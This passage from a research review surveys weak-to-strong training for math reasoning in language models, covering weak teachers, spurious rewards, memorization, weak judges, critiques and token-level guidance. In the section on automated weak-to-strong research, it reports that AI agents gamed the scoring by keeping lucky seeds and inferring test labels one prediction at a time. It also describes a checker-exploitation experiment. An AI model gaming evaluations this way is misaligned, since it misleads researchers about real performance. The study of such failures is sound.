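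Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) came closer to using a weaker teacher in *SwS*. They identified problems that a student kept failing, generated new ones on the same topics and had a teacher supply the answers. They kept a new problem only if some, but not all, of the student's attempts matched the teacher's answer. Like Yang and colleagues' agreement filter, this removes many wrong labels, but not those that come from mistakes both models make often.

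The student improved after training on answers from a teacher that the paper describes as generally weaker, but in the paper's own table the teacher was ahead on GSM8K, by 93.3% to 92.0%, and in six of seven MATH categories. The teacher was behind only in geometry, where the student rose from 66.8% to 67.5%, and on the 2024 AIME, where the student rose from 13.8% to 17.5%. The AIME gain is the better evidence, since a similar student that just trained for longer on its original problems reached 14.5%. But AIME has only 30 problems, and most of the other gains came in areas where the teacher was stronger.

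### Gains from random rewards

Almost all these successes involve Qwen models, which can also improve when the reward contains no information about correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 7B student that Yuan and colleagues used, with five kinds of reward. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH.

| Reward given for | Gain on MATH, in points |
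|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's earlier majority answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| A final answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss and rewards for wrong answers rarely helped Llama or OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. A Qwen model can therefore seem to learn from a weak teacher's labels when almost any reward would have had a similar effect.

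Shao and colleagues attribute part of the effect to GRPO's limit on how far an update can change a token's probability. In an example from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the limit is 20% and a token has a probability of 0.85, so the upper bound is 1.02, which no probability can reach. The limit therefore restricts only decreases for such a token, and even random rewards make likely tokens more likely. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised the share of answers that reasoned in computer code from 65% to over 90%. Before training, 60.9% of answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without it.

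Wu and colleagues think the main reason is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH test problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen's rate was zero. They then trained Qwen on randomly generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in its training data. Performance improved steadily with correct rewards, did not improve reliably with random rewards, and quickly collapsed when wrong answers were rewarded.

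Memorization may not fully explain the gain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that explanation because the training data it used do not appear among Qwen's listed sources, though this is weaker evidence than a model completing test problems from memory. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that random rewards can also draw out existing ability in OLMo and Llama. Under either explanation, the gain comes from what the student had already learned.

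A third possibility is that the reported starting scores were too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most had understated how well the models did before training, often because of poor prompts or answer formats. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, Yuan and colleagues report a starting score of 60.2%, Shao and colleagues 49.4% and Liang and colleagues 72.0%.

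This weakens Yuan and colleagues' case for learning from wrong solutions. Against a baseline of 72.0%, the 7B students trained on all solutions or only incorrect ones gained nothing, and the one trained on correct solutions gained 7 points. Memorization is less of a concern for their results on Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, because Qwen could complete only 0.37% of its problems from memory. But much of the gain there may have come from learning how to present an answer. The student trained on only incorrect solutions rose from 13.6% to 37.9%, while Liang and colleagues measured the untrained model at 35.7%. The test settings differed, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

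The same objections apply to Rahman and colleagues' finding that Qwen tolerates 70% wrong labels in mathematics, and to the MATH gains in *SwS*. They apply less to the repaired Llama model and to the Llama student that improved only when Uzunoğlu and colleagues filtered its weak labels. They also don't explain the harm done by the 0.5B teacher, because memorized test problems would have raised the student's score.

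### Which errors a student inherits

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) offers an explanation of how a student can correct its supervisor. It covers two effects. In pseudolabel correction, the student is more accurate than the labels it learned from. In coverage expansion, the student also does well on kinds of examples that the supervisor left unlabelled. Both depend on a condition called expansion, which roughly means that examples with a wrong label or no label have many correctly labelled neighbours.

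Suppose the supervisor labels one example wrongly and nine similar examples correctly. A student that treats similar examples alike can't reproduce the wrong label without getting the other nine wrong, so it fits the labels better by ignoring the error. If the supervisor mislabels all ten in the same way, nothing in the training data contradicts the mistake.

In mathematics, an occasional arithmetic slip is like a single wrong label, and a student can average it out over many solutions. But if the teacher overlooks the word "twice" in every problem, the student can learn that systematic error as a rule. This fits Burns and colleagues' result with randomly flipped labels.

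Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show why a supervisor's accuracy need not predict what its student learns. They divide the supervisor's error into a part that the student is able to represent, which it inherits, and a part that it can't represent, which it filters out. In the simplest case, with error measured as the average squared difference from the truth:

student's error = error after training on correct labels + inherited part of the supervisor's error

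They construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the student can represent the larger part of the supervisors' error. In a simulation, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions, but 0.34 when they were structured.

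A more capable student can represent more of the truth, but possibly also more of its teacher's mistakes. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) similarly finds that, in linear regression, the student copies the teacher's errors on the patterns it learns and reduces them elsewhere.

Neither of the two main theories was tested on multi-step reasoning. Lang and colleagues' theory concerns classification, where each example has one label, and it isn't obvious what counts as a neighbour of a written solution. Li and Cai assume the student learns by linear regression or a similar method, and their experiments use only synthetic data.

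Reinforcement learning experiments test the difference between consistent and occasional errors more directly. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models on arithmetic tasks with a faulty checker that accepted wrong answers if the response contained the word "python". Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the checker made the same error half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it, and training was only slightly slower than normal. The errors were planted, however, and a weak teacher's solutions are likely to mix random errors with mistakes it makes every time.

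## Using the weak model as a judge, critic or guide

A weak model can also help train a student without writing solutions for it to copy. It can judge the student's solutions, criticize them, or shift the probabilities of the words the student writes. In mathematics, checking an answer can be easier than finding it. For example, substituting a number into an equation takes less skill than solving the equation. The student trains on its own attempts, so it doesn't imitate the weak model's faulty steps. But a model that can't solve a problem may miss a subtle error in a solution, and training then rewards that error.

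### Judging finished solutions

The highest PGR from a weak supervisor on a mathematical task comes from using the supervisor as a judge. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 look for better weak-to-strong training methods. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, about eight times larger. The agents worked for five days and cost about $18,000.

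In the math test, the student received a problem with a finished solution and classified the solution as right or wrong. The training problems came from DAPO-Math-17K, and a separate test used problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. The agents had developed their methods on a different task, predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. On that task, they reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers who had spent seven days tuning four known methods.

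The best method that Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in detail scored 0.93. In outline, it works like this:

1. Without using labels, find a direction in the student's internal activations along which contradictory statements get opposite values. This technique is called contrast-consistent search.
2. The direction separates good replies from bad ones but doesn't show which side is which. Choose the side that agrees more often with the weak supervisor's labels.
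3. Fine-tune the student mainly on examples where the direction and the weak label agree.
4. Try small random changes to the student's weights, and move toward those that make its choices more confident and more consistent when the two replies swap places.
5. Repeat with 16 random starting points and combine the predictions.

The fourth step needs no labels. The student is consistent if it gives reply A a 90% chance of being better in either position, and inconsistent if it gives 90% to whichever reply comes first. The weak supervisor therefore supplies rough labels, and much of the remaining signal comes from the student.

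The researchers then applied two of the agents' methods to math and coding, adjusting only their settings. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding. The second method reached 0.75 on math but made the coding results worse. It relied heavily on the student's untrained judgments, which were much poorer for code.

The student did not train on correct labels, but those labels helped select the methods. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time. Some tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest, and some worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction at a time. The math result is less exposed to this problem because the methods came from another task. A PGR of 0.94 means the student easily beat its supervisor. It probably beat its own untrained judgment too, since the baselines, most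 of which scored around 0.2, included prompting without training.

A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 was less successful, with a gain of 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the trial's method as the agents' most effective, but the technical account identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The trial also used chat preferences, so it doesn't test whether the math result holds for larger models.

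Judging a solution is a classification task in which the student chooses between two labels, as in most of the original weak-to-strong experiments. A high score therefore doesn't show that the student can write better solutions or proofs. A good judge could supply the reward for training a model to solve problems, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues did not test this.

### What the strong model can do without a supervisor

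One agent always picked the most common answer. This shortcut was disqualified, but it suggests that a student could do well on the math test without a supervisor. The same concern applies when a student learns to solve problems, because it can train on its own majority answer. In the spurious-reward experiments, training on majority answers helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B almost as much as training on correct answers, so a weak supervisor would have had little to add.

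Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed the supervisor from a judging task. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of true/false labels that fit together according to the pretrained model:

1. Label a few solutions at random, typically eight.
2. Pick another solution and have the model predict its label, with the solutions labelled so far in the prompt.
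3. If two different answers to the same problem are both marked true, change the labels to remove the contradiction.
4. Keep the new labels if they improve the overall score. Occasionally keep them even if they don't, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

The score rewards labels that the model can predict from all the others and subtracts a penalty for contradictions:

score = α × predictability − number of contradictions

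Here α sets the weight on predictability. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels it has produced.

In one test of ICM, Llama 3.1 8B judged whether solutions to GSM8K problems were correct. A solution counted as correct only if its steps were also right, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked against reference solutions. Without training, Llama was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. Its accuracy rose to 77.0% after training on its own ICM labels, compared with 78.1% after training on correct labels and 75.1% after training on labels from GPT-4o, each decided by a majority of ten judgments.

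Correct labels improved the result by only 1.1 points over the model's own labels, so a weak supervisor could have added very little. Even labels from GPT-4o, a much stronger model, did slightly worse than the model's own. But the experiment had no weak supervisor, so it doesn't directly measure what one would add. ICM could also use the several solutions to each problem, because its rule against contradictions links their labels.

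*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the same data with one right and one wrong solution per problem, so the most common answer gives no clue to which is right. It tested several methods that use no labels, though not ICM itself, and others that train on easier labelled tasks. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points.

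A model without a supervisor can therefore pick up on agreement instead of correctness. A weak supervisor might help if the same cue didn't mislead it, but Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong methods. A model also needs a supervisor when it can't guess what people want. In another test by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than chance. Mathematical correctness is a much more familiar concept, so the supervisor has less to convey.

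ICM's complexity doesn't seem essential. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried simpler methods on the same datasets. One method repeatedly puts the model's own labels back into its prompt as examples. Canavan and colleagues report that this gives labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) relates both methods to a search for the behaviours that are jointly most likely under the pretrained model. On this account, both methods bring out what the model has already learned.

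Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train a reward model from Claude 4 Sonnet, then used its scores to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. The assistant scored higher on chat and safety than one trained with human labels, but lower on math and coding. A separate Claude reward model graded both assistants, so these results don't measure final-answer accuracy. But they suggest that good human labels still helped in math, even though the model had judged grade-school solutions well without them.

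### Learning from weak critiques

Criticizing an answer is easier than judging it, because a comment such as "check the boundary case" can help even if the critic can't produce the correct answer. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) first tested this without training. Qwen3-8B answered 60 AIME problems, Qwen3-1.7B criticized the answers, and Qwen3-8B revised them. Qwen3-1.7B scored 40.00% on its own, while Qwen3-8B scored 71.67% before revision and 75.00% after.

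This process did not use the correct answers, and its score was higher than either model's unaided score. But the gain was only two problems, and it may have come from giving the large model a second attempt at each one. Jin and colleagues did not compare this method with having the large model revise its answers using its own critique.

Their training method, on-policy critique distillation, aims to make the benefit permanent. "On-policy" means that the student trains on answers it has just written. Each round has five steps:

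1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question.
2. The weak model criticizes each answer.
3. The strong model revises each answer using the critique.
4. The researchers keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.
5. They run the strong model on its original answer twice, with and without the critique in the prompt. Training moves the word probabilities it produces without the critique toward those it produces with it.

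The next round starts from the updated model, which makes different mistakes and receives new critiques. After training, the model answers without a critic.

The reasoning experiment used GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, rather than mathematics. Qwen3-1.7B-Base supervised Qwen3-4B-Base on 129 questions, and the researchers tested the student on another 121. The student's average accuracy rose from 38.22% to 42.67% in the best of ten rounds, but fell to 39.26% by the last. The best gain amounts to about five more correct answers, and the final gain to about one.

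Jin and colleagues highlight the best average accuracy together with the best chance of getting at least one of eight answers right, 76.86%, but the two figures come from different rounds. The 76.86% came from the last round, when average accuracy had almost returned to its starting point.

The filter in step 4 also brought correct answers into the training. The student beat its own baseline, at least briefly, but the experiment includes neither a score for the weak model on these questions nor a student trained on its own critiques with the same filter. The gain therefore can't be credited to the weak critic, and whether the method improves mathematical reasoning remains untested.

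### Guiding each word with two small models

A critique comments on a whole answer, but a supervisor can also guide the student word by word. In ordinary on-policy distillation, the student writes a solution and a teacher assigns probabilities to the possible next words at each position. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, which risks pulling the student down to the teacher's level when the teacher is weaker.

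Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, avoid this by using the difference between two small models, one better than the other. Their method, W2S-OPD, has three steps:

1. The student writes its own solution.
2. At each token, the two small models and a frozen copy of the original student assign probabilities to the possible next tokens.
3. The researchers combine these into a target and train the student toward it.

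The target probability of a token is proportional to

original student's probability × (better small model's probability ÷ worse small model's probability)^α

where α controls the strength of the guidance. Suppose the right next word is "double" and the wrong one is "add", and the student gives each a probability of 50%. The better small model gives "double" 30% and the worse one gives it 10%. With α at 1, the ratio is 3 for "double" and about 0.78 for "add", so the target for "double" is about 79%. Both small models prefer the wrong word, but the difference between them points toward the right one.

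A mistake that both small models make with equal probability therefore cancels out, while one that the better model makes more often is passed on to the student.

Yu and colleagues tested three kinds of pair with Qwen3-8B as the student. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, across four recent high-school competitions, two AIME and two HMMT (a contest run by students at Harvard and MIT).

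| Better and worse small model | Better small model alone | Student before | Student after | Use of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B after and before reinforcement learning | 48.8 | 17.0 | 51.8 | To train the better small model |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B | 14.9 | 17.0 | 23.0 | None in the guidance or student training |
| Qwen3-4B with a correct and a wrong hint | 14.9 | 17.0 | 18.4 | To write the hints |

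The gain of almost 35 points in the first row is not an example of weak supervision, because the 4B teacher, though smaller than the student, had become far better at these problems through reinforcement learning. The student did overtake the teacher, whereas ordinary distillation from the same teacher left the student at 46.5%.

The second row is the best test of weak-to-strong generalization because both supervisors were weaker than the student, scoring 14.9% and 1.7%. The student still gained 6 points. Its accuracy rose on all four competitions, although almost half of the gain came from one, where accuracy rose from 9.0% to 20.1%. When the researchers replaced the 0.6B model with a 1.7B model, the student reached only 21.7%. This fits the method, which should give a smaller gain when the supervisors differ less.

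However, the student's starting score understates its ability. Yu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with its "thinking" mode off, so it didn't write long reasoning before answering. On the two AIME competitions, it averaged 23.6% before training and 29.5% after training with the two weaker models. Jin and colleagues measured the same model at 71.67% on these competitions with thinking mode on. Even the student trained with the much better 4B model averaged only 64.5%. The two weaker models may therefore have brought out part of an ability that turning on thinking mode would have brought out more fully.

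Yu and colleagues also didn't train the student on its own majority answers. Since Qwen models can improve even with random rewards, that comparison would help show how much the small models contributed. Another control, using an unrelated pair of small models, would show whether the gain depends on one model being better than the other.

### Using small models' failures without training

Small models' mistakes can also help a larger model at inference time. *CritICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) has Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters attempt about 15,000 GSM8K and MATH training problems, and uses the correct answers to identify their failures. GPT-4o-mini then classifies the mistakes and writes critiques. The simpler version of the method puts critiques of the most common kinds of mistake into the larger model's prompt.

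With five ordinary worked examples in its prompt, Qwen2.5-72B scored 80.5% on MATH. CritICL raised this to 84.0%, compared with 83.2% for a majority vote over five answers from the same model. CritICL's lead over the majority vote, about 40 of 5,000 problems, is statistically significant, but its 0.4-point lead on GSM8K could be chance. CritICL also needs only one answer per problem. The majority baseline is somewhat doubtful, though, because its score fell to 81.0% with seven answers, and extra votes normally help or make little difference.

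The type of mistake seems to matter. Critiques based on the failures of small Llama models gave 82.3% accuracy, which fell to 81.6% when Wu, He and colleagues shuffled the labels that match critiques to kinds of mistake. The small models therefore contributed some information about which errors to avoid, but GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanations, and identifying the failures required an answer key.
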